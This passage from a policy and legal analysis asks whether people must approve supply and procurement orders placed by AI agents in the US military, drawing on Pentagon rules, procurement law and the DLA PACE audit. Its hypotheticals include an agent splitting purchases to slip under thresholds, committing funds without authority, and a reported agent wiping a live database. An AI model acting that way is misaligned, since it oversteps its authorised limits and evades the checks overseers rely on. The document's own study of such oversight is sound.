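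Some Pentagon guidance requires human approval, but it applies to code rather than supply orders. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires human review and approval of AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. The instruction can apply to supply software. If an AI tool rewrote the code that calculates reorder points, someone would have to review the new code before it went into use, but the instruction would not require approval of the orders the code then placed. The review could catch an error in the formula, but it would not stop an order based on a faulty meter reading.

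Army Cyber Command, whose agents work on the Army's networks, takes a different approach. In October 2026 its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that staff decide for each task whether an agent may act alone or a person should check its work (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). For now a human is in the loop for everything the agents do, and the command plans to relax this as the agents prove reliable. A supply command could copy the method by first requiring approval of every order, then dropping the requirement for parts the agent had handled well. But this is one headquarters' practice, and Eubank could change it at any time.

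### Agent Network and the problem of keeping track

The Pentagon's best-known project for AI agents, Agent Network, has been about finding targets. It launched on 25 June 2026. The Pentagon's chief AI office leads it, with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America as partners. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The two companies named in the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* are Palantir, which already supplies the Maven targeting system, and Lumbra, a smaller firm that provides software for coordinating agents.

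The announcement says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself, that commanders "remain in charge of every decision", and that the department will subject the system to rigorous testing and oversight. It does not mention supply orders. The omission is understandable, since a wrong strike is much worse than a wrong requisition, but the strongest public promise of human control over Pentagon agents therefore concerns work that a supply agent doesn't do.

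Supply agents might still end up on the same network. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that officials want to offer agents through a common network so that units don't have to build their own, and that they describe people as keeping "supervisory roles". A supervisor may be much less involved in each order than a commander who is in charge of every decision. If the department extended the network to logistics, it would have to choose between those two roles.

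In the day's coverage, Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* also cited a Pentagon intelligence security official with no direct link to the project, who said that many offices were already deploying agents and that people could build their own. The official was enthusiastic, but called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

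Hegseth's strategy aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. If one in a hundred built an agent, the department would have 30,000 of them. Some would probably belong to supply clerks, and an agent that worked through a clerk's own account might leave records showing only that the clerk had sent the order. A rule for orders placed by AI would be hard to enforce if nobody could tell which orders those were.

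Illia Pashkov, who founded SINT Labs and edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that the danger is a confident agent "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". He cited a company whose agent had wiped a live database. In the workshop, his three remedies would be limits on what the agent may order, a record of what it did, and a named sergeant who answers for it. None of them explicitly requires a human to approve orders in advance, although "owns the call" could be read that way.

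The article also quotes an older and more technical objection from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces, and Sikka argues that it will inevitably make things up when a task needs more. This may be a serious problem for an agent that plans supplies for a whole campaign, but it is less of a problem for one that reorders alternators, because that agent can use ordinary software for the reorder calculation.

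The department's promises look most fragile on testing. Starting from the Agent Network announcement, Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices and found that agents weaken eight assumptions behind them. One is that the system in service is still the one the testers examined. An agent that keeps a memory changes as it works, even if nobody updates it. Hegseth's strategy weakens this assumption further because it calls for deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of their release. An ordering agent that passed its tests in March could be running on a different model by May.

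Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can still support narrow claims, such as that an agent stays within limits that software enforces while the agent runs. They also want approvals to expire and any remaining doubt to have a named owner. They studied command systems and did not assess how well people can supervise agents, so their work can't settle whether the sergeant should approve each order. It does suggest that having tested an agent is a poor reason to remove the sergeant's approval permanently.

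### What Congress has required

Congress could require human approval through the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy and which no Pentagon board can waive. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to create a department-wide policy on the security and governance of AI and a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models. These provisions are broad enough to cover models used in logistics, but neither requires a person to approve a system's individual actions.

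The National Defense Authorization Act for 2027 was not yet law in mid-November 2026. The House version, passed on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme would cover AI in procurement and in operation, so an agent's order for 290 units of unneeded oil might be reported, but only after someone noticed the mistake. The committee's earlier text, summarized in MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, also included a framework for deploying AI models faster.

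The Senate failed to open debate on its own bill in July. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both chambers as trying to check the Pentagon's power over policy but mostly agreeable about innovation. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urges lawmakers to add safeguards to the final act. They still had time to do so on 17 November, when Congress had yet to negotiate and pass a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine told reporters he expected the act and the defence budget to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine*).

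### Britain, NATO, the UN and the EU

Britain has the most developed rulebook outside the United States. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, turns the principles of the ministry's 2022 policy into instructions that its staff must follow. It covers AI throughout British defence, including logistics. Teams must assess an AI system's risks over its whole life, and senior officers are responsible for making sure they do. How much human control a system needs depends on its purpose and risks, so a British workshop would have to decide for itself whether a person must approve its alternator agent's orders. It might well require approval at first.

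NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use also apply to a supply agent. They are a political commitment by the allies. The "governability" principle closely resembles the Pentagon's "governable".

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, is not legally binding either. Its description of military AI includes finance, payroll and personnel systems as well as weapons, so it also covers an ordering agent. Under the declaration, endorsing states should have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses and should be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. They should also train users to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. This training is relevant to the sergeant, who could satisfy any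 approval rule by clicking "approve" forty times without reading the orders. The declaration leaves rules on approving individual actions to each state.

The UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI in the military domain are recommendations and contain no approval rule for logistics. The first, from December 2024, affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked governments for their views, with a focus on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons. That discussion could include supply. A follow-up resolution in 2025 continued the talks.

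The EU's AI Act is binding law with penalties, but it does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover an army's own ordering agent. If a company sells the same stock program to supermarkets and armies, it must meet whatever duties the act places on the civilian product, but the army's use remains exempt. Those duties would do little to ensure human approval of supply orders, since routine stock ordering is not among the act's listed high-risk uses. For high-risk uses, the act mostly requires that people can oversee the system and intervene. It requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for some biometric identification.

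### No approval rule for AI orders

None of the public rules in the table requires a person to approve a supply order because AI placed it.

| Rule | Does it bind? | Does it reach logistics? | What it requires of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon principles, 2020 | Yes, and probably still in force | Yes | Judgment, care and a way to switch the system off |
| National security framework, 2024 | Almost certainly not any more | Only for high-impact uses | Oversight |
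| NSPM-11, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Ability to monitor and correct |
| OMB's M-25-21, 2025 | Yes, outside national security systems | Yes, with extra duties for high-impact uses | Oversight of high-impact uses |
| Pentagon AI strategy, 2026 | Yes | Yes, in general terms | No approval requirement |
| Pentagon software instruction, 2026 | Yes | Only the code of supply software | Approval of critical AI-written changes |
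| Defence act for 2026, main AI provisions | Yes | Yes | Assessment and governance of systems |
| House bill for 2027, AI incident programme | Not yet law | Yes | Reporting of incidents |
| JSP 936 | Yes, on British defence staff | Yes | Control suited to the risk |
| NATO principles | Politically | Yes | Ability to intervene and deactivate |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | Yes | Oversight and training |
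| UN resolutions, 2024 and 2025 | No | Yes, as a subject for discussion | No approval requirement |
| EU AI Act | Not on exclusively military uses | No | Nothing for an army's own agent |

An unpublished rule could still exist. NSPM-11's annex is classified, and a command can set its own approval requirement without making it public. The Enterprise Agents playbook might also include one.

The older supply rules still apply to everyone, including AI agents. DLA's review by urgency, for example, depends on the order's code, regardless of who or what entered the order. For procurement orders, US law restricts who may commit the government to pay a supplier, whatever software prepared the paperwork.

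## Who may legally commit the government to buy?

Under US procurement law, only an official with the right authority can commit the government to pay a supplier. Other laws control the money, and some hold individual officials responsible for mistakes. Commanders and supply officers control requisitions and can delegate the job, so the rules for requisitions are looser.

Suppose the depots run out of alternators. The workshop's agent finds a local dealer who will sell twelve for $400 each, or $4,800 in all. An agent at DLA proposes to restock the depots with 1,000 at the same price, for $400,000. Both would be procurement orders, but different people may approve them.

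### The contracting officer's authority

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for federal purchasing. The Trump administration's overhaul moved its rule on contracting officers' authority from section 1.602 to section 1.402. The new text in *FAR Overhaul* reads, "Only contracting officers may sign, administer, or terminate contracts on behalf of the Government." Agencies must appoint these officers in writing, on a certificate that states any special limits on their authority.

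Contracting officers used to be able to bind the government "only to the extent of the authority delegated to them" and can now bind it "based on" that authority, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's comparison of the old and new wording. The old text also prohibited any contract unless the officer had ensured that it met all legal requirements, whereas the new text lists that check among the officer's responsibilities before signing. The new language is softer but probably changes little, because the certificate must still state the limits of the officer's authority and courts enforce those limits under much older case law.

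DoD's *Class Deviation*, a temporary departure from the published regulation, required contracting officers to use the new version from 1 February 2026. To make the change permanent, the FAR Council, which issues the regulation, published proposed rules in June and September 2026 and still had a last set to propose, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*. Until the council finishes, the old section 1.602 remains in the official code while Pentagon staff work from 1.402.

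### Must the officer be a human being?

Under US law, agencies can let ordinary staff buy things up to the micro-purchase threshold, usually with a government purchase card. Contracting officers may use shortened buying procedures up to the simplified acquisition threshold. A final rule in the Federal Register (2025) raised the first limit from $10,000 to $15,000 and the second from $250,000 to $350,000. Both changes took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT*. The limits are higher for purchases that support a contingency operation, such as a military deployment in a crisis, and the law firm Pillsbury lists those figures.

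| Threshold since 1 October 2025 | Ordinary purchases | Contingency, inside the US | Contingency, outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-purchase | $15,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| Simplified acquisition | $350,000 | $1 million | $2 million |

At $400,000, DLA's order is above the ordinary simplified acquisition threshold. Under the Pentagon's rules, to award a contract of that size "a person must" have completed the required contracting courses, worked for two years in a contracting position and earned a bachelor's degree. The rules exempt some people from the degree requirement, including members of a contingency contracting force, and allow waivers. But the rules come from a statute about the qualifications of employees and service members, so software cannot become a contracting officer at this level.

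The workshop's $4,800 order is a micro-purchase. The FAR encourages agencies to give micro-purchase authority to employees and service members who will use the goods, and requires those appointments to be in writing. The supply sergeant could therefore hold this authority without being a contracting officer, but the AI agent cannot hold it because it is neither an employee nor a service member.

The law is less explicit about purchases between $15,000 and $350,000. The case for requiring a human there relies more on the FAR's definitions, which have long described a contracting officer as "a person" and a signature as the symbol of "an individual". These definitions are weaker protection than a statute, because an agency can depart from the FAR where no statute, executive order or other regulation prevents it. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board might try to waive them. Federal law would be an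 obstacle, because it requires agencies to run a career programme for selecting and appointing contracting officers, and that requirement seems hard to apply to software.

The overhaul also introduces regular reviews of rules that no statute requires. Under the version the Pentagon now uses, such rules expire after four years unless the FAR Council renews them. Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* explains that under the proposed permanent version, provisions and clauses would instead stay in force until the council removed them through a formal rulemaking. OMB (2026) promises a review with public input at least every four years. The parts of the signing rule that rest only on regulation could therefore come up for debate repeatedly.

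National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* describes a September 2026 proposal to direct officers to use simplified procedures for commercial purchases of up to $9 million, or $15 million in certain emergencies. Simplified procedures cut paperwork and time, but an authorized contracting officer still has to make the purchase. An agent could also misuse the thresholds by dividing a $60,000 purchase into five $12,000 orders that each look like a micro-purchase. The FAR has long prohibited buyers from splitting a purchase to stay under a limit.

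### Signing without reading

A rule that a contracting officer must sign does not quite require the officer to study each order. Before signing, the officer must ensure that the contract meets all legal requirements and that funds are available. The FAR also gives officers "wide latitude to exercise business judgment". An officer could plausibly meet the requirement by reading an AI agent's one-page summary, checking the funds, and signing.

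It is less clear whether an officer could set rules in advance and let software apply the signature. One argument for allowing this is that software is a tool, like a rubber stamp, and the FAR has long accepted electronic signatures. However, the FAR's definition of a signature requires the individual's knowledge and consent, and a present intention to authenticate the document. An officer who is asleep when the agent sends an order can hardly have a present intention to authenticate it. This objection seems stronger for an AI agent that chooses the supplier and quantity than for a script that applies the officer's exact instructions. The Pentagon's inspector general has made a finding on computer-applied signatures.

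AI may do much more of the work before an officer signs. The FAR's guiding principles let staff use a practice that is in the government's interest if the FAR does not address it and no law, order or regulation prohibits it. In October 2026, no federal acquisition rule governed how agencies could use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). DLA's agent could therefore compare prices, rank suppliers and draft the award for an officer to sign.

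Some agencies have set their own limits. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* quotes a solicitation that reserves final award decisions for "duly appointed Government personnel" and promises not to delegate them to any AI tool, though that promise covers only the one solicitation. The law firm also asks how losing bidders could tell whether a human or a chatbot had rejected them.

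A losing bidder who suspects that an AI agent chose the winner can challenge the award in court. Jessica Tillipman explains in Notice & Comment that the Court of Federal Claims asks whether the agency gave a reasoned explanation that connects the facts to its choice. In large negotiated competitions, the FAR also makes a designated official responsible for the selection. An officer who signed an AI agent's ranking without understanding it might struggle to defend the award. That risk gives officers an incentive to read the file, but it depends on losing bidders suing, and hardly any will sue over an order as small as twelve alternators.

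Federal law also reserves "inherently governmental" functions for government employees, and awarding contracts is a standard example. Congress and the agencies developed this rule to control outsourcing, so it is unclear whether the rule applies to software that the government itself runs. The argument that it applies is stronger if a vendor runs the agent and decides how the agent chooses suppliers.

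### What if the agent promises to buy anyway?

Suppose the workshop's agent emails the dealer, "Please send twelve alternators at $400 each," and nobody with authority has approved the purchase. The dealer delivers them and sends an invoice.

If the dealer had dealt with a company's agent, the company would probably have to pay. Under the private law of agency, a business can be bound when it leads others to reasonably believe that someone has authority to act for it, which lawyers call apparent authority. The US government is bound only by actual authority, meaning authority it really gave.

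The leading case is *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1947. A local representative of a government insurer assured farmers in Idaho that it would cover their reseeded wheat, although a published regulation excluded it. Drought destroyed the crop, and the court held that the insurer did not have to pay, because anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its representative lacks authority. This rule is harsh on the dealer with the alternators, who has no easy way to check what an agent's account is authorized to do.

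The FAR calls an agreement like the dealer's an "unauthorized commitment" if it fails to bind the government solely because the government's representative lacked authority. A senior official can later approve, or "ratify," such an agreement. The government must have accepted the goods or otherwise benefited, the price must be fair and reasonable, and funds must have been available when the commitment was made. The contract must also have been one that an authorized officer could properly have signed. A contracting officer must recommend payment, and a lawyer must agree.

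The twelve alternators could well pass those tests. A human would then have approved the order, but only after delivery, and several officials would have spent time on a $4,800 purchase. The definition also assumes that a "Government representative" made the commitment. Officials would probably treat the person responsible for the agent as that representative, but the FAR was not written for orders placed by AI agents.

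Changing a contract also requires authority. A contracting officer may appoint a representative to help monitor a contract, but that representative cannot change its price, quantity or delivery terms, or pass the role on to anyone else. If DLA's agent told the supplier that 800 alternators would be enough, it would be trying to change the quantity, which even the officer's human representative cannot do. The agent could instead draft the change for the contracting officer.

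### Controls on the money

A contracting officer's signature does not provide the money. Three sets of fiscal rules apply at different points in a purchase.

The Antideficiency Act prohibits officers and employees from making or authorizing obligations or payments beyond the funds available. It also prohibits them from committing the government to pay before Congress has provided the money, unless another law allows it. Those who break the act can be suspended without pay or dismissed. Those who do so knowingly and willfully can also be fined up to $5,000 and imprisoned for up to two years, though almost no one is prosecuted. The agency must report violations to the president and Congress.

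The act applies to people, so an AI agent cannot be disciplined under it. If an agent overspent, investigators would look for the official who authorized its orders or gave it access to the account. A willful violation would be hard to prove if that official had expected the agent to stay within budget. A unit can exceed an informal spending target without violating the act, as long as the formal account stays within its limit.

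Software could enforce this limit better than a person. Suppose an account has $30,000 left, and two agents each check the balance before ordering $20,000 of parts. Each order fits within the balance, but together they exceed it by $10,000. Two supervisors approving the orders separately might miss this. A system that reserves the money as soon as the first order arrives would reject the second.

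An agency may record an obligation only if it has documentary evidence of a kind listed in federal law. For an ordinary purchase, that means a binding written agreement for specific goods or services, made for an authorized purpose before the funds expire. The agreement can be electronic. In 1991 the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, accepted that contracts made by electronic data exchange could qualify if the technology offered as much assurance as ink on paper.

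This rule does not itself require a person to approve each order, but the agreement must be binding, so the record depends on the contracting officer's authority. A log may prove that an agent sent an order for 1,000 alternators at 02:14, but not that anyone had authority to buy them.

Finally, a certifying officer must confirm that a payment is legal and correct before the government pays. These officers are personally liable for repaying improper payments, though they can obtain relief in some cases, such as when they relied on official records and could not have discovered the error with reasonable diligence. Another law lets the Pentagon hold other staff liable if they negligently give a certifying officer bad information. That could give a sergeant a reason to count a delivery of twelve alternators before confirming it, instead of relying on an AI agent's report.

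Even this strict rule does not require someone to inspect every payment. Federal law lets agencies check some smaller payment claims by statistical sampling, and it protects certifying officers who follow the sampling procedure in good faith. Personal liability can therefore coexist with a good deal of automation. Certifying officers also usually see the invoice only after the supplier has delivered the goods.

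| Control | When it applies | Does it attach to a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting officer's authority | Before the government signs a contract | Yes, to an official appointed in writing |
| Antideficiency Act | When someone makes or authorizes an obligation or payment | Yes, to officers and employees |
| Documentary evidence | When the agency records an obligation | No, it attaches to the record |
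| Certifying officer's liability | Before payment | Yes, to the official who certifies |

### Who may approve a requisition?

If the depots do have alternators, the workshop can send a requisition, and the person who approves it doesn't need a contracting officer's certificate. Authority over requisitions comes through command and supply channels, so a colonel without contracting authority may still approve a requisition for twelve alternators.

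The Army's regulation on unit-level supply, AR 710-2, makes commanders and accountable supply officers responsible for requests and allows them to delegate the work. They have traditionally delegated it on DA Form 1687, which lists the people who may request or receive supplies for a unit, with their signatures. The form has no place for an AI agent, but an agent could work through the account of a person listed on it.

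In practice, the settings in GCSS-Army determine much of what software may release automatically. Once a user has validated a request in ZPARK, it can proceed without a manager's review unless it triggers a release rule. The Army could keep a person at that first step, or let an agent validate requests and have people handle only those that trigger a rule.

No federal statute appears to reserve that first step for a person, as contracting law does for large awards. A commander's delegation is also much easier to change than a contracting officer's qualifications. Army policy and computer security rules may still prevent an agent from using a soldier's account, but these protections are weaker, and a waiver could remove them.

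Fiscal rules still apply, however. DLA buys stock through a revolving fund, and units pay for the items they order out of their own budgets. GCSS-Army obligates a unit's money when it processes a request. A runaway agent could therefore exhaust a battalion's parts budget without a contracting officer seeing an order. The Antideficiency Act would limit the damage only if the system blocked orders once the money ran out or someone noticed in time.

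### Does electronic-agent law help a government buyer?

American law has recognized contracts made by software for more than twenty years. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. The term covers simple ordering scripts as well as AI agents. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about it.

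A state law of this kind cannot give a federal employee, or a federal computer, authority to spend federal money. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is more relevant. It bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

It is usually easy to attribute a program's purchases to a company. If a supermarket sets up a program to buy flour, the supermarket is responsible for what the program buys. For the government, attribution depends on actual authority. E-SIGN would prevent an agency from escaping a contract merely because software sent the order, but it would not help the dealer if nobody with authority had agreed to buy the alternators. The dealer could argue that a contracting officer had authorized the agent's orders in advance. That argument would depend on what the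 officer had approved and had the power to approve, and the agent's own permissions would be weak evidence of either.

If a contracting officer places a proper order and the supplier's software accepts it, the supplier will have trouble escaping the contract by showing that none of its staff read the order.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The Model Law has legal force only where a country enacts it. Under its terms, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

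Under the model law, a party also cannot rely on an automated action if it knew, or should have known, that the other side could not reasonably have expected that action. If a workshop that normally buys twelve alternators sends an order for 12,000, a supplier that recognized the mistake could not simply ship them all and demand payment. An order for 24 would be much harder to challenge, because the supplier might reasonably think the workshop needed them.

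This rule would be useful to a government buyer, but the model law does not create authority to spend public money. If Congress enacted it without changing procurement law, a federal agency would still need a contracting officer. The more promising legal route is for that officer to sign a contract that sets the items, prices, quantity limits and ordering method in advance. An agent could then signal when the unit needed a delivery. Another official might have to approve each signal, depending on the contract and especially on whether the signal created a new obligation or only called for goods the government had already agreed to buy.

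### Australia's version

Australia has similar rules. Under its Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013, the secretary of the Department of Defence may approve spending and enter into arrangements for the Commonwealth, and may delegate these powers in writing to officials. A delegate who approves a commitment of money must record the approval in writing as soon as practicable.

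Australia's Electronic Transactions Act, which binds the government, also recognizes contracts between automated systems when no person has reviewed each action. An alternator contract would therefore not fail merely because two programs had exchanged the messages. An official would still need delegated power to spend the money and make the contract.

Australian law treats approving spending and entering into a contract as separate powers, which different officials may hold. One official in the department could approve a fixed sum for alternators, and another could enter into a standing contract under which software requests deliveries. The written approval would show who had agreed to spend the money, and how much, even if nobody had looked at the software's latest request for twelve alternators.

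## What happened when the Pentagon let software award contracts?

In May 2004, the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) started using Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation (PACE), a program that requested quotes from suppliers, compared them, chose a winner and issued the purchase order. Most of its orders were fully automated awards, in which no person acted between the solicitation and the award. PACE put a contracting officer's electronic signature on each of these orders without notifying the officer.

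PACE was rule-based software, not an AI agent. DLA had decided in advance which tests it would apply, so the same request with the same quotes should always have produced the same result. But PACE committed the government to pay suppliers hundreds of thousands of times without a human approval step, and auditors later reviewed the results.

*Controls Governing the Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation System Need Improvement* (2012), a report by the Department of Defense Inspector General, covers fiscal years 2008 to 2010 (October 2007 to September 2010). It was one of the audits Congress had ordered of spare parts bought for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. An official at the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) centre in Columbus, Ohio, told the auditors that DLA had a limited number of contracting staff and wanted to free them for more complex work, such as long-term contracts. DLA also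 wanted to use less paper and move suppliers' quotes from an electronic bulletin board to a website.

### From purchase request to signed order

Suppose that in 2009 DLA needed 50 alternators at about $400 each, a $20,000 purchase.

PACE first compared the purchase request with its exclusion tables, which listed stock numbers, classes of goods, priority codes and project codes that needed different treatment. The tables determined whether PACE handled the whole purchase, collected and evaluated the quotes but left the award to a person, only collected the quotes, or left everything to a buyer.

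If the alternators passed, PACE posted a solicitation on DLA's Internet Bid Board System, the website where suppliers submit quotes. Suppliers generally had 14 days to quote. For purchases up to $3,000, a faster version of the process could make an award after three days. PACE could also extend the deadline so that suppliers could quote again.

It then rejected any quote that did not match the solicitation exactly. It also checked that the supplier was not suspended or debarred and, if DLA had reserved the purchase for small businesses, that the supplier was eligible. If every quote contained an exception to the terms, the purchase went to a human buyer.

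PACE then tested the best quote against past prices, adjusting for quantity and time and taking account of the lowest price DLA had paid in the previous 12 months. If the quote passed, PACE issued the order and signed it in the officer's name. If PACE had a likely winner but the price looked too high, a "second look" buyer decided. Purchases that PACE could not decide for other reasons went to the buyer normally responsible for the item.

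| How DLA made the award | Awards, fiscal 2008–2010 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, fast process, up to $3,000 | 241,891 | $199 million |
| Software alone, normal process, above $3,000 and up to $100,000 | 91,413 | $1,312 million |
| Software picked a supplier, then a buyer took a second look | 177,102 | $569 million |
| Buyer made the decision after PACE could not | 28,085 | $115 million |
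| No type recorded | 83 | $1 million |

The first two rows show the 333,304 fully automated awards, which were worth about $1.5 billion and made up 62 per cent of everything PACE awarded. DLA's medical buyers said in a 2006 pamphlet that a "successful PACE item is never viewed by a buyer".

People still handled the other 38 per cent, which were the purchases that had failed a test. But a bad order could pass every test, because none of the steps that the inspector general described checked whether the forces needed the goods. If a faulty meter or a mistyped requisition had led DLA to request the 50 alternators, PACE would still have bought them, provided that the price was acceptable.

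The software itself seems to have worked well. The auditors tested the data for missing and duplicate records, checked whether PACE had excluded what it should have, and followed requests through to award. They found no error rate above 0.5 per cent, but they objected to the rules DLA had given the program and to how little anyone checked its work.

### Does approving the rules count as approving the contract?

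A contracting officer who took part in PACE agreed once to let the program use their signature. The inspector general found that the officer then received no notice of an award, before or after PACE made it. This is level 8 at best on the ten-level scale of automation, where a person learns what the computer has done only by asking.

The auditors concluded that DLA had broken two laws and the FAR. The Government Paperwork Elimination Act of 1998 describes an electronic signature as a method of identifying a particular person as the source of a message and indicating that person's approval of its contents. The E-SIGN Act of 2000 requires a person to execute or adopt the signature intending to sign "the record", and the FAR requires a present intention to authenticate "the writing". The auditors read each text as referring to a particular document, and reasoned that an officer cannot intend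 to sign a document without having seen it.

If the auditors were right, the problem was more than a paperwork error, because an order that does not bind the government cannot support an obligation. In the audit's summary, they describe the obligations on all 333,304 contracts as invalid, but in the detailed finding they argue only that the practice called their validity into question. The more cautious claim is the better one, because an inspector general can't settle what a statute means, and the auditors cited no court ruling on orders like these.

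DLA rejected the finding in March 2012. Its lawyers argued that the officers knew PACE would issue a series of purchase orders under their names and, by agreeing to this, intended to authenticate every order. They pointed out that E-SIGN defines an electronic agent as a program that acts "without review or action by an individual at the time", so Congress had expected that nobody would look at each transaction. The FAR also let agencies use electronic signatures to produce purchase orders "by automated methods".

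DLA mainly argued by comparing PACE to a human agent. A principal tells an agent what it may do, and the agent's acts within those limits count as the principal's own. Here the officer was the principal, PACE was the agent, and the limits were the program's rules for seeking quotes, judging them and issuing orders. If the officer had to approve each order as it went out, there would be no point in having an agent.

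In November 2011, while the audit was under way, DLA issued a policy requiring officers to sign a statement naming PACE as their electronic agent and accepting that its awards would bind the government. Officers also had to take training in PACE's rules. DLA said that the Pentagon's director of procurement policy and general counsel's office supported DLA's position. It also complained that the audit team's lawyer had declined to meet.

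None of this persuaded the inspector general, whose reply relied on E-SIGN's condition that an electronic agent's action be attributable to the person it binds. Here that person was a federal agency, which only a contracting officer could bind. The auditors argued that knowing in general how PACE worked did not amount to approving a specific contract. They read the FAR as requiring a separate intention each time the officer's signature went on an order.

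The auditors have the stronger argument on attribution. DLA relied on the officer's authority to make PACE's orders count as the government's. But the dispute was about whether an officer may lend that authority to a program, and DLA assumed that an officer may when it compared PACE to a human agent.

DLA has a stronger argument that an officer need not see the document, since courts usually hold people to contracts they signed without reading. But those people knew they were signing that contract, while an officer whose signature PACE used did not know the order existed. The FAR's phrase about automated methods doesn't clearly support DLA either, since it might refer only to a program that prints signatures on orders an officer has already approved.

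Following the auditors' interpretation would not necessarily have produced better orders, since an officer can approve an order without reading it. But it would have taken fairly little staff time. At two minutes an order, approving 333,304 orders would have taken about 11,100 hours over three years, or roughly two officers working full time. At ten minutes an order, enough for at least a glance at past prices, DLA would have needed about ten officers. Neither number seems prohibitive for an agency that managed some five million items, although waiting for an officer would have slowed the awards.

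DLA's argument is also much weaker for an AI agent. An officer who had learned PACE's rules could predict which quotes it would accept, but an officer approving an AI agent in advance would agree only to a goal and some limits.

The inspector general asked DLA to stop the automatic signatures and find a lawful alternative, and requested a further reply by 5 July 2012. It is unclear how the two resolved that recommendation or whether DLA changed its method of signing. DLA continued its automated purchasing. Training slides for suppliers in the Wisconsin Procurement Institute's *Acquisition Hour* (2019) cover the 53rd revision of DLA's master solicitation for automated purchases, dated December 2018.

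### A single margin for small and large purchases

The audit's second complaint was about how PACE decided whether a price was reasonable. For automated awards above $3,000, it applied the same percentage to every purchase. The Pentagon blacked out the percentage before releasing the inspector general's report, but an example left visible gives a margin of $22,500 on a $90,000 item, or 25 per cent.

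The 25 per cent figure probably came from older rules. When PACE began, Pentagon regulations barred officers from buying certain spare parts from a sole supplier if the price had risen by 25 per cent or more over the previous 12 months. That limit is reasonable as a trigger for alarm, but loose as the ordinary test for an award that no person will look at. On a $4,000 purchase it allows an extra $1,000, and an officer's time might cost a fair part of that. On a $90,000 purchase it allows an extra $22,500, which could pay for several weeks of an officer's work.

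This kind of yearly test also lets prices climb. Suppose DLA buys alternators once a year from the same supplier, and each price becomes the baseline for the next. The price of a $400 alternator could rise to just under $500, then $625, then $781. It would pass the test every time and nearly double in three years. Competition would normally prevent this, but some military parts have only one maker.

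Most of the purchases were small, and much of the money was not in them.

| Value of award | Number of fully automated awards | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3,000, up to $10,000 | 56,139 | $306 million |
| Above $10,000, up to $30,000 | 24,470 | $415 million |
| Above $30,000, up to $50,000 | 5,602 | $216 million |
| Above $50,000, up to $70,000 | 2,575 | $152 million |
| Above $70,000, up to $90,000 | 1,753 | $140 million |
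| Above $90,000, up to $100,000 | 874 | $83 million |

Awards above $30,000 made up 12 per cent of this group and 45 per cent of its value. DLA made about 10,800 of them in three years, or around 14 each working day across the whole agency. It could have required a person to approve each of those awards and kept the other 97 per cent of its fully automated orders as they were.

The auditors instead recommended a percentage that varies with the size of the purchase. They found that DLA's test could not ensure the best value, but they did not show that DLA had overpaid. If every award above $30,000 had been 25 per cent over a fair price, the excess would have been about $118 million. The real figure could be far lower, since suppliers were bidding against each other and did not all price at the limit.

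DLA readily accepted this recommendation. In December 2011 it changed PACE so that each of its supply chains could set its own percentage, and it planned a further change in April 2012 to allow different tests for different values. Because PACE was rule-based software, DLA could correct every later award by changing a setting, whereas retraining hundreds of buyers would have taken much longer and worked less evenly. The original mistake had been expensive for the same reason, since one loose percentage had governed 91,413 awards.

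### Who was checking the prices?

DLA's directive required its supply centres to review a sample of the previous month's smaller purchases for overpricing. Because no person approved the automated awards beforehand, this review was the main chance to catch a bad price. The inspector general found that the reviews included few of the automated awards.

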